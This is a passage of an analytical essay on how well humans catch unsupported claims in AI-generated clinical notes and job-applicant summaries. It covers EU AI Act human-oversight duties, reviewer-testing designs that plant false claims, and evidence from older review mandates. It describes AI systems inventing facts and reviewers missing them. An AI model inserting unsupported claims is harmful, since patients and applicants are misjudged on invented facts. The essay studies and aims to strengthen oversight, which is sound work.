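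Physicians also rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. They gave a rating of 3 or more to 23 of the 41 drafts with hallucinations (56%) and 19 of the 64 with omissions (30%). One draft included an unsupported history of osteoporosis, and another included an instruction for the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Of all the drafts, 19 (5.3%) had an error rated 4 or 5.

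The physicians checked the drafts from memory, not against transcripts. The median evaluation came 3.9 hours after the visit, and a quarter came more than 21 hours after it. The 11.5% is therefore the share of drafts in which they reported a hallucination. They may have missed others or wrongly flagged some statements because they had forgotten part of the conversation.

Asgari and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence review found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences. At that rate, a similarly close reading of thirty-sentence notes might find at least one hallucination in about 36% of them, if hallucinations were spread at random. That is three times the share in the pilot, but it doesn't prove that the physicians missed two thirds of the hallucinations. The two studies used different systems and definitions, and hallucinations probably cluster in certain notes.

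The pilot also recorded how much physicians changed the drafts, though only for 960 notes. The median change was 9.0% of the words, and 14.9% of the notes were left unedited. Physicians' individual averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. If unedited drafts were as likely as the others to contain a hallucination, about 1.7% of all notes, or some 130 of the 7,545, would have gone into the record unedited with a hallucination. The real number could be lower, since physicians presumably edit drafts when they see a fault, or higher, since they don't see every fault. Edited notes can contain hallucinations too, as in Biro and colleagues' simulation, where some physicians edited a faulty draft but left the fault in.

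### What clinicians change

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with the final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. It divided the changes into 713 edit units, each containing the sentences that a change affected. One unit could involve several kinds of content.

| Content of the edit | Share of edit units |
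|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Social circumstances | 17.8% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |

Clinicians catch some unsupported claims. Guo and colleagues found that clinicians editing drafts removed symptoms that seemed to come from earlier context and had no supporting evidence from the visit. They also weakened claims that went further than the evidence, for instance by changing "due to" to "likely due to". Such edits were uncommon, which could mean either that drafts seldom overstated things or that clinicians seldom noticed.

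Other corrections took less effort. One draft said a patient took "one pump" of the epilepsy drug Keppra twice a day, and a clinician changed the dose to 500 mg. Anyone who knows the drug would spot that mistake, but a wrong dose would be less obvious if it were plausible.

Many edits did not correct mistakes. Clinicians added specialist detail, replaced everyday words with medical terms and turned long paragraphs into lists, so heavy editing may only reflect a doctor's strong preferences about style. Guo and colleagues chose only notes with edits, had no recordings, and did not verify whether the drafts or the final notes were correct. Like Charlotin's database, the study describes errors that people caught and can't show how many they missed.

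### Claims with nowhere to look

A doctor's memory of a visit has some advantages over a written record. The doctor can often reject "start aspirin for ankle pain" immediately, without searching sixty pages, and may recognise that a topic never came up. But memory fades over a day of similar appointments, and a doctor can't search it for a word. It is probably least reliable for what the doctor usually says or does. One draft in the Davis pilot contained advice on substance abuse that the physician had not given. That physician noticed, but another who gives such advice most days might easily think they had given it.

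Other readers also can't check a note against the doctor's memory of the visit. In court, if a lawyer misses a false quotation, the opposing lawyer still has a reason to look for it, and the judge can open the same opinion. If a clinic doesn't keep the recording or transcript, the next doctor to read "history of osteoporosis" has only the note and perhaps older records that don't mention it. The patient could object, but only if someone asks or the patient reads the note.

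The court cases show that errors can get through even when a lookup is easy, because lawyers don't always do it. Wilkins filed his second draft without review, and the government lawyer in *Fivehouse* did not verify his. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, likewise found that a lawyer had used AI to draft much or all of a brief and then failed to verify it. These lawyers skipped the check rather than misjudging the citations. A firm can do a lot to prevent such faults by making sure that someone checks the final version.

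Ensuring that someone checks the draft would help less with visit notes than with court filings. A careful doctor can read every line and still not know whether the patient mentioned a symptom. Unsupported claims in notes are also less likely to be counted as errors, because nobody can later disprove them by looking them up. Thousands of court errors have been recorded, and far fewer errors in notes, but this difference is weak evidence about which profession reviews AI output better.

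Taylor and colleagues suggest that future studies have several reviewers compare AI notes with transcripts of the visits. If those studies also included the final notes, researchers could calculate the hit rate in ordinary practice, which is the share of unsupported claims in the AI drafts that doctors removed.

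## What does Article 14 of the EU AI Act require of human oversight?

The EU's AI Act follows the model of product safety law, whereas an American lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for every citation in it, whatever software wrote the draft. Article 14, the Act's rule on human oversight, places duties mainly on the *provider*, the company that develops an AI system or puts it on the market. The *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, has separate duties under Article 26. Both articles cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and neither applies before December 2027.

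### The five paragraphs

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use (paragraph 1 of the official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page). The article sets no measure of effectiveness, such as a hit rate or a minimum time per case.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. This aim covers inaccuracy only where it creates such a risk, so it would clearly include an invented criminal record in a CV summary but probably not an invented hobby.

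Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system where technically feasible, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For a tool that summarises documents, the provider might build in a link from each sentence to the passage behind it, or specify that the deployer's reviewers read the original before acting on the summary. Writing that instruction takes the provider almost no effort, but it works only if reviewers read the original, which they often don't do.

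Paragraph 4 lists five things that the people who oversee the system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it, including for anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
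- (e) intervene or bring the system safely to a halt.

These are all abilities, and a provider can supply them without anyone ever checking a particular output.

Only paragraph 5 requires such a check, and only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The second check adds little if the same lookalikes fool both people. The two-person rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

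### What the deployer owes

The deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use.

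Authority matters because a reviewer who can't overrule the system can't correct anything. Competence and training guarantee less, since flawed advice misled even the AI-trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so an employer decides how many summaries each reviewer handles in a day. "Necessary support" could include enough time to check them, but the article doesn't mention time.

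### Which systems, and from when

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under other EU laws listed in Annex I. Or it can be intended for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas including employment, education, law enforcement and the administration of justice. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

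The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply Annex III to particular tools. Adding a human reviewer does not by itself take a tool out of the high-risk class. Classification depends on the use the provider intends, but some tools with a listed use are not high-risk because they do only narrow or preparatory work.

| Tool | Likely status under the draft | Reason |
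|---|---|---|
| Scores or ranks job applicants | High-risk | Influences who is hired |
| Sorts CV information into a searchable database | Exempt | Limited task with no material effect on selection |
| Drafts judgments or picks precedents to fit a case | High-risk | Helps a judge interpret or apply the law |
| Searches case law by keyword | Not high-risk | Retrieves sources without interpreting them |
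| Helps a lawyer write a brief | Not high-risk | The lawyer does not act for the court |
| General chatbot | Usually not high-risk, if the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses | No listed use among its intended purposes |

So a brief like the one in *Brooks*, with its seven false quotations, would fall outside Article 14 even if a lawyer in Paris had filed it. Most of the failures in Charlotin's database involve material that parties or their lawyers submitted to a court, which the draft leaves out. Annex III doesn't list writing visit notes either, so an ambient scribe used only for that would probably come under Article 14 only if it counted as a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

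The chatbot can lose its exemption. In the draft's general principles, the European Commission treats a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing promotes them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that an employer who turns an ordinary chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants may also take on the provider's duties under Article 25. The draft is not binding, and the target for a final version is the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

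The high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Commission had wanted the start to depend on whether technical standards were ready, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates.

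A provider that lawfully puts a hiring tool on the market before 2 December 2027 can keep selling it afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Switching to a new underlying language model might well count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

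### One sentence about a job applicant

Suppose that Ms L., an invented applicant, wants a job as a payroll manager. Her CV lists one job that ended in June 2021 and another that began in March 2023. Nothing in her application explains the gap or mentions children. An AI summary of the application includes this sentence:

> She took time out between 2021 and 2023 to raise her children.

No source supports the sentence, though it may be true. It seems a natural explanation for the gap, so a recruiter who has noticed the gap has little reason to check it. Ms L. could also lose an interview because of it if the recruiter would rather not hire a mother. That might be sex discrimination, so the sentence creates the kind of risk to fundamental rights that Article 14 is meant to prevent.

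Whether Article 14 would apply depends on what the tool is for. The draft guidelines treat a tool as high-risk if it produces "competence profiles that condition shortlisting", but one that only presents facts, such as an unaltered employment history, may not be high-risk. The European Commission's *Employment* examples also exempt software that only organises CV information for recruiters to search. A summariser could be high-risk or exempt. Its provider makes the first assessment, but can't claim an exemption if the tool profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate them.

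This is an awkward place to draw the line, because a recruiter may be more likely to check a fit score of 62 than a plain statement about how an applicant spent two years. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the exemptions on similar grounds, arguing that people can rely too heavily on a system meant only to support them. One exemption covers tools that detect departures from past decisions, provided they don't influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". Laux and Ruschemeier object that the Act sets no standard for the person doing this review. The later draft guidelines partly address this objection by defining "proper" review as meaningful and comprehensive, but they give no way to verify that it took place.

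Suppose the tool also rates how well each applicant fits the job, which makes it clearly high-risk. The recruiter then has all the protection that Article 14 offers. Which part of it would help the recruiter detect the unsupported sentence about children?

Paragraph 4(a) looks the most promising, because an invented fact is arguably an anomaly. But it covers monitoring how the system operates, and a fluent, plausible sentence looks like normal operation. A provider could argue that it only needs to warn that summaries sometimes contain errors. Paragraph 4(b) would make the recruiter more wary without showing which sentence to doubt. The right to disregard an output, in paragraph 4(d), helps only a recruiter who already has a reason to use it, and the stop button in 4(e) does not help.

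That leaves paragraph 4(c), on interpretation. The recruiter understands what the sentence means but doesn't know whether it came from the application. A court might decide that interpreting a summary correctly includes knowing which parts come from the original, but the text doesn't require this. It refers only to taking into account the interpretation tools "available" and doesn't require anyone to build them.

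Recital 73, part of the Act's introductory explanation, comes closer. As reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it states that high-risk systems should include, as appropriate, mechanisms to guide and inform the person overseeing them. A mark beside every sentence with no matching source passage would be one such mechanism. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but don't create duties.

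The best legal argument probably starts from paragraph 1. If recruiters can't tell which statements have no source, they can't oversee the tool effectively, so the provider has designed it badly. This reading is reasonable, and Laux and Ruschemeier also treat effectiveness as the legal standard, but it relies on the general word "effectively". Article 14 mentions anomalies, interpretation and automation bias, but not whether a source supports an output. Paragraph 5 shows that the legislators could require people to verify individual outputs, but they did so only for biometric matches.

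### Do Articles 13 and 15 fill the gap?

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the instructions for use must also declare the relevant accuracy metrics, but the article doesn't name any. A provider of a hiring tool might report how often its ratings agree with those of experienced recruiters, which would reveal nothing about individual sentences. A metric that compared statements with the truth could count the sentence about Ms L. as correct if she did spend those years raising children.

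Even the right metric wouldn't show the recruiter which sentences are unsupported. If the provider declares that 98.5% of sentences in its summaries are supported, an employer with 200 applications and ten sentences in each summary should expect about 30 unsupported sentences among 2,000. The employer can plan for that number and perhaps refuse to buy the tool.

Article 13, which covers information for deployers, offers somewhat more. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must describe known or foreseeable circumstances of use that may put fundamental rights at risk. A provider that knows its model tends to explain gaps in employment arguably has to warn the employer. Such a specific warning could be useful, since the students in the Boston University experiment checked summaries more often after a warning about summaries.

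The instructions must also cover the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider whose tool links sentences to their sources must describe the links, but this clause doesn't require a provider to add links to a tool that lacks them. An employer could therefore receive an error rate and a warning under Articles 13 and 15, and the recruiter would still have to compare each sentence with the application.

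### Who answers for automation bias?

Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they find little explanation for this in the law's drafting history. They mainly object that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the parties that should bear it.

The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls workload, training, working conditions and whether reviewers have to account for their decisions, all of which can affect automation bias. Yet only the provider has an explicit duty to make reviewers aware of this bias, and Article 26 doesn't mention it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read Articles 14 and 26 together, so that deployers must also enable awareness as far as they control the causes. They call this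 reading possible and plausible, and the wording probably doesn't support a stronger claim.

They also worry that providers will treat the duty as a matter of notification, satisfied by a line on the screen reading "AI can make mistakes; please check". They argue that the law should require measures that reduce the bias, including those that don't raise awareness of it, such as a lighter workload.

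A cautious provider may go too far the other way and encourage reviewers to distrust everything. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that such overcorrection can also harm deployers and the people affected. A general warning may make reviewers stricter without making them better at telling faulty claims from sound ones. A recruiter who stops believing true statements about applicants' qualifications could do as much damage as one who believes the sentence about Ms L.

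Enforcement is harder still, because awareness is a state of mind and a single bad decision is rarely enough to prove that automation bias caused it. Re-creating a particular oversight arrangement as an experiment would be expensive, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what reviewers knew about the bias or check the time stamps on their decisions. For example, a recruiter who approved forty summaries in ten minutes can't have compared many of them with the applications.

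An employer that complies with Article 14 may still be restricted by EU data protection law, which limits decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data. In its *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether the final decision rested decisively on the automated result, even if a person had the formal power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an employer could meet the AI Act's oversight duties, with a recruiter fully aware of automation bias, and still have made an automated decision under data protection law.

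The deepest difficulty they raise is that nobody can call a decision biased without some idea of what the unbiased decision would have been. In an example they take from Langer and colleagues, a provider considers its hiring tool fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. The tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool fails the provider's test. A reviewer might still judge the selection fair. The provider's threshold would not bind the reviewer, because EU discrimination law depends more on context than on a fixed statistic. With groups this small, inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal.

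It is hard to show that a reviewer deferred too much to the machine if the provider, the reviewer and a court can all reasonably disagree about the right outcome. Laux and Ruschemeier add that, for court decisions, no correct answer exists outside the legal procedure.

This objection has less force against unsupported claims than against decisions. Deciding whether Ms L. should get an interview takes judgment, but anyone can read the few pages of her application and see whether they mention children. An authority could therefore establish that the sentence had no source without having to decide who deserved the job. Proving that the recruiter relied on the sentence would be much harder, because Ms L. might not have been given an interview anyway.

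## How are oversight mandates put into practice, and can their effect be tested?

Article 14's duties don't apply until December 2027, so nobody can yet measure their effect on applicants like Ms L. But agencies, standards bodies and companies are already preparing for them, and older laws in several countries require a person to review software's recommendations.

### Preparing for Article 14

Spain's AI supervisory agency probably offers the most practical official advice. In a non-binding guideline on human oversight, AESIA (2025) recommends a "forced error" mode, in which a system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether staff notice them. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training. In one example, a system that controls an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to spot the error, mark it and enter the right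 dose. In another, a benefits system proposes an amount that doesn't fit a family's income and needs.

In both examples, the reviewer has figures that conflict with the output, but nothing in Ms L.'s application conflicts with the sentence about her children. A provider could easily plant a sentence like that, but AESIA doesn't suggest it, and the guideline has no instruction for reviewers to check claims against sources. It also doesn't specify how many errors to plant or how many of them staff should catch.

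AESIA also recommends that systems record what the software proposed and what the person finally did. An employer could use those records to calculate an *override rate*, the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject.

The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 help a company work out whether its tool is high-risk, but not how to oversee it. Separate guidelines on the requirements are to follow. Under the draft, the Commission would treat several AI systems as a single system if together they materially influence a decision about a person. A provider therefore couldn't easily avoid Article 14 by selling the tool that summarises applications separately from the one that scores them.

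Technical standards may eventually matter more than either document. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. AESIA's guideline cites by number a planned European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. By May 2026, the draft with that number, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covered only logging, and human oversight had moved to a separate part.

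DIN, the German standards body, published that part in August as its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October. It includes clauses on testing for automation bias, on overload and on reviewing outputs afterwards. No heading mentions checking an output against its sources, although the clauses on interpreting outputs could still require it. International guidance on human oversight had also reached draft by November 2025, according to DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025).

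Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) provide a much more detailed list of questions for recruitment in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. It turns Articles 9 to 15 and an annex on documentation into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. They wrote it with staff of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, for providers who build hiring tools on another company's language model.

Forty of the questions concern Article 14. They cover, for example, what information the overseer gets in each case, whether more than one person reviews the case, and how the system logs overrides. One is about whether overseers can correct parsing errors, which are mistakes in extracting facts from a CV. A recruiter could find such a mistake only by comparing the output with the CV, but none of the forty questions is about whether anyone does this.

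So a company could follow all the published advice on oversight and never ask its recruiters to look for sentences without a source. That may change when the standard is final.

### Checklists and experiments

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, compare two ways an authority could check whether a company's oversight works. In the first, an auditor would use a checklist to confirm that overseers have been told about automation bias and adequately trained, and that the system has a stop button. In the second, researchers would run an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set time, and record whether they detect faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override the right outputs.

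Checklists are easy to use, but a company can satisfy one without effective oversight. Experiments measure effectiveness directly, but they take time and expertise, and a result from one workplace may not apply to another. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. But a checklist can give a clear result without showing whether oversight is effective. A recruiter who has completed the training and has a stop button can still approve forty summaries in ten minutes. It would make more sense to require an experiment whenever a missed fault could do serious harm.

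Audits that rely on documents have the same weakness. In *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems. Each excerpt was meant to show compliance with one of five articles of the AI Act, including Article 14. Three of six annotators with legal training scored each excerpt from 1 to 5 for the probability that the system complied. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues consider too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from two annotators, one who scored harshly and one who scored generously.

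Gemini 2.5 Pro, by now an old model, did this job well, scoring 113 of the 120 excerpts within one point of the experts' median. But even perfect agreement would show only that the documents describe a compliant system, because a provider can write that "trained recruiters verify each summary" even if they don't.

Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that Article 14 requires a capability, while a regulator can observe only procedure, such as who was assigned and what training they had. In his view, a provider can certify the capability only by promising to pay if oversight fails. Bauer runs a compliance firm, so he has a commercial interest in the question. He is right that training records are poor evidence of ability, but a regulator who can order an experiment isn't limited to records.

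Reviewers' detection of unsupported claims is easier to test by experiment than their detection of unfair outputs, because researchers know that a sentence they planted has no source but may not agree on which outputs are unfair.

### A test with planted claims

Suppose an employer wants to know how well its recruiters catch unsupported sentences in the hiring tool's summaries. It could start by changing the identifying details in copies of old applications and having the tool summarise them. Two checkers would then compare every sentence with the application and remove any that it doesn't support. They would have to be thorough, because if a recruiter flagged an unsupported sentence they had missed, the test would count it as a false alarm.

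The employer would then plant unsupported sentences in the summaries, ideally ones the tool had invented about other people. They should be plausible, such as "She took time out to raise her children" for a CV with a suitable gap, because an obviously absurd sentence would make the test too easy. Recruiters would review the summaries at their usual pace, with the applications available, and flag anything that had no source. The software should also log whether they opened each application, to help distinguish recruiters who didn't check from those who checked but missed the planted sentence.

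Suppose the employer wants to be confident that the recruiters' true hit rate for such sentences is above 80%. Catching 80 of 100 planted sentences isn't enough, since a team with a true rate of 75% could easily do that by luck. The recruiters would have to catch at least 87, which a team with a true rate of exactly 80% would do less than 5% of the time. A team with a true rate of 90% would pass about 88% of the time.

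That calculation treats the 100 results as independent, but a careless recruiter tends to miss several sentences. A standard correction multiplies the sample by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of planted sentences per recruiter and ρ is the correlation between one recruiter's results. If each recruiter sees five planted sentences and ρ is 0.2, the factor is 1.8. The test then needs 180 planted sentences and 36 recruiters, who together must catch about 157.

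The total amount of reading depends on how rare the planted sentences are. The table assumes ten sentences per summary and five minutes to review each one.

| Share of sentences planted | Sentences to review | Summaries | Total reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 12,000 | 1,200 | 100 hours |
| 5% | 3,600 | 360 | 30 hours |
| 10% | 1,800 | 180 | 15 hours |

The first row is closest to ordinary work if the tool is fairly reliable. The last takes much less work but probably makes the recruiters look better at catching faults than they are, since people tend to catch a larger share of faults when faults are common. Marino and colleagues cite estimates that a compliance assessment under the AI Act can take up to two and a half days and cost €7,500 per system. The test in the first row would take about five times as long, not counting the checkers' work.

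The employer could prepare fewer summaries by having several recruiters review each one. With six recruiters per summary, it would need only 200 summaries, but the result would then depend on 30 different planted sentences instead of 180. Biro and colleagues' simulation had this limitation more severely, because its 20 physicians all saw the same four faulty drafts.

The test doesn't require any knowledge of how the model works. Punzi and colleagues explain that a company building a hiring tool on someone else's model is legally responsible for the tool but receives only part of the documentation that the model's maker must prepare for the authorities. That gap makes it hard to explain why the tool invents claims, but it doesn't prevent anyone from measuring whether recruiters notice them.

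### What a pass mark would have to settle

An 80% hit rate is only an example, and the AI Act does not give a better number. At that rate, an employer checking 2,000 summary sentences, 30 of them unsupported, would miss 6 of the unsupported ones. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the sentences say. An invented hobby matters less than an invented career break, so a regulator might reasonably require a higher hit rate for claims that could affect who gets an interview.

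A pass mark also needs a limit on false alarms. In the largest version of the test, a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 2% would produce 144 correct flags and about 236 wrong ones. Some employers would accept that, since checking a flag takes little time when the application is short. At others, recruiters would soon stop taking flags seriously.

The mark could apply to a whole team or to each person, but five planted sentences are too few to measure an individual's ability reliably. A recruiter who catches 80% of such sentences in the long run would miss two or more of the five about 26% of the time. Judging individuals fairly would take far more material, and most employers probably wouldn't pay for it.

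The result also depends on who chooses the planted sentences. A provider who wanted a good result could choose easy ones, and a hit rate of 90% on absurd claims would not show how well reviewers detect plausible ones. An independent body could keep a secret collection of unsupported claims that AI systems have actually produced, and replace it regularly. Langer and colleagues note that it is also unclear how often to repeat such tests, for instance after a software update or a change of staff. A new underlying model may invent different kinds of sentences, so an earlier pass would be weak evidence that reviewers can detect them.

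Recruiters who know they are taking a test will probably read more carefully than usual. Airport security avoids this problem by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage during normal shifts and telling the screener afterwards. AESIA would allow planted errors only in test environments, because in live use they could cause a real mistake. The concern is reasonable, but software could remove a planted sentence before anyone acts on the summary, or employers could mix invented applicants in with real ones.

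Even a good result would show only how well recruiters detect unsupported claims, not whether Article 14 improved their detection. To estimate the effect of Article 14, researchers could run the same test at employers whose hiring tools must comply from December 2027 and at employers whose older tools are exempt. The comparison would be imperfect because older tools may also make more mistakes, but giving both groups the same planted sentences would remove part of that difference.

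### What older mandates have produced

Langer and colleagues list Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries that already require some human involvement in automated decisions. EU data protection law allows some fully automated decisions with serious effects, but the people affected can usually demand that a human intervene.

Courts sometimes examine whether a human review was real. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whom Uber had dismissed for suspected fraud. Uber said that its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic. The ruling shows that a company can lose in court over a token review, but not how common such reviews are.

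Figures from other mandates suggest that reviewers may rarely change decisions made by software. Under a Polish scheme that began in 2014, software sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Job centre staff could change the profile. According to Niklas (2019), writing for the research group AlgorithmWatch, they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, partly because they lacked time and feared trouble with their supervisors.

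A low override rate isn't proof of poor oversight, because the software may have been right. In the terms used for reviewers of claims, the override rate is

p × h + (1 − p) × f

where p is the share of faulty outputs, h is the hit rate and f is the false alarm rate. Suppose the staff overrode 1% of profiles and never changed a correct one. If 1% of the profiles were wrong, they caught every error, but if 20% were wrong, they caught only one in twenty. The logs that AESIA recommends would therefore be much more useful together with an independent audit of how many outputs were faulty.

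Time per case can be more revealing. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that software at Cigna, an American health insurer, flagged payment requests for denial, and doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so this figure is evidence of poor review even if we don't know how many denials were wrong. A longer average would have shown only that the doctors had time to review the files, not that they reviewed them well.

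Arizona has since passed a stricter rule than Article 14, which does not require a check of each case. From July 2026, an insurer's medical director must individually review every denial that involves medical judgment, and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. This review may still miss unsupported claims. A director could read an AI summary that says "the patient has not tried physiotherapy" and form an independent judgment on that basis without checking the claim. Whether the director has to open the underlying record therefore matters more than whether the judgment is independent.

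All of these mandates concern decisions, and none of the figures measures how often reviewers catch unsupported claims. The figures do show that people with the legal power to override a system may lack the time or incentive to use it.

### Do mandates make poor systems look safe?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, examined 41 such policies and argued that people are unable to do what they require, even when the policies are implemented well. He argued that the requirement then does harm, because it makes a faulty system seem acceptable and shifts the blame to the person who failed to correct it. The legal scholar Melanie Fink also argues that mandates can legitimise poor systems.

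There is good evidence that reviewers often miss AI errors. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance, though that is a share of their errors, not of all cases. But the experts who judged the short QAGS-C news summaries caught about 88% of the faulty ones. Reviewers seem able to catch errors when the source is short and they have time, which many workplaces don't provide.

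The claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because that requires knowing whether an organisation would have used a poor system if it couldn't cite a human reviewer as a safeguard. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a provider can't take a tool out of the high-risk class just by adding a human reviewer, which blocks one form of the problem. Within that class, a well-documented oversight procedure could still help a poor tool pass an assessment that relies on documents.

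Defenders of mandates reply that a named reviewer gives the affected person someone to hold responsible. This is valuable after a mistake, when Ms L. wants to know who rejected her and why. There is weaker support for the idea that accountability prevents mistakes. In Le and Kunz's experiments, it had only a small, indirect effect on whether workers accepted a false summary, and fines have not stopped lawyers from filing invented cases. Green's worry about blame also applies, because a recruiter with two minutes per summary may be the wrong person to hold responsible.

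The power to stop a system is a better argument, because it doesn't depend on catching every fault. In the example of the employer with 30 unsupported sentences among 2,000, recruiters who caught only 40% of them would still find 12, enough to show that the tool invents things about applicants. The employer could then suspend it or demand a fix, but only if somebody collects the reports. If twelve recruiters each find one invented sentence and delete it without reporting it, each may think it was a rare slip. The argument also shows only what overseers could do, and an employer that has paid for a tool may be reluctant to switch it off.

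Other defenders accept that much current oversight is poor and want to improve it. McClune's *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (2026) argues that the reviewer needs a real job, and that oversight "should cost a little up front and save us a great deal after". Langer and colleagues say such a job would require software that supports the reviewer, careful selection and training, and decent working conditions. This is a fair reply to evidence from places like Cigna, where the process left doctors no time to read. But it depends on organisations paying for good oversight when a cheaper version satisfies the law. Small firms may struggle even if they are willing. The EU's postponement law simplifies their documentation, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes, but simpler paperwork won't help them find out whether their reviewers catch anything.

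The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Green doesn't want to remove people from decisions. He proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. Testing reviewers with planted unsupported claims could supply part of that evidence. If a failed test meant that the employer couldn't use the tool until its reviewers did better, the mandate would make it harder to pass off a poor system as safe. If a signed training record is enough to comply, Green's criticism seems largely right.

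## Which aids help reviewers find unsupported claims?

A test with planted claims can show that recruiters miss sentences like the one about Ms L.'s children, but it won't help them catch such sentences. Some aids shorten the search for support, for instance by breaking the output into smaller pieces or showing reviewers the relevant passages. Others try to make reviewers more careful. Nearly all the experiments on these aids used false answers rather than claims missing from a given source, so their results apply only loosely to unsupported claims.

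### Asking smaller questions

The sentence about Ms L. was "She took time out between 2021 and 2023 to raise her children." A recruiter who checks it as a whole may find the gap in her CV and feel satisfied. Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, use software to split a sentence into short questions with answers, each about a single relation. Ms L.'s sentence would become roughly this:

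- Who took time out? She did.
- When did she take time out? Between 2021 and 2023.
- Why did she take time out? To raise her children.
- Whom did she raise? Her children.

Annotators start with the answers alone and decide whether the source mentions or implies each one. Nothing in Ms L.'s application mentions children, so annotators would mark the last two answers "not covered", and both count as unsupported without further work. They then judge whether the source supports the remaining pairs. The gap in the CV arguably implies that she took time out, though she may have done freelance work and left it off.

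Asking about coverage first gives the recruiter something more definite to look for. They look for any mention of children or family, rather than anything that might explain the gap. They still have to read to the end of the application to confirm that there is no such mention.

But checking coverage alone isn't enough. If Ms L.'s cover letter mentioned two children at school, "her children" would pass the coverage check, and reviewers would need the later question to see that the letter never connects them with the gap. In a real example from the study, a model wrote that a paraglider had fallen in the Annalong Valley. The article mentioned the valley as the place where the rescue team was training, 30 miles from where he had fallen.

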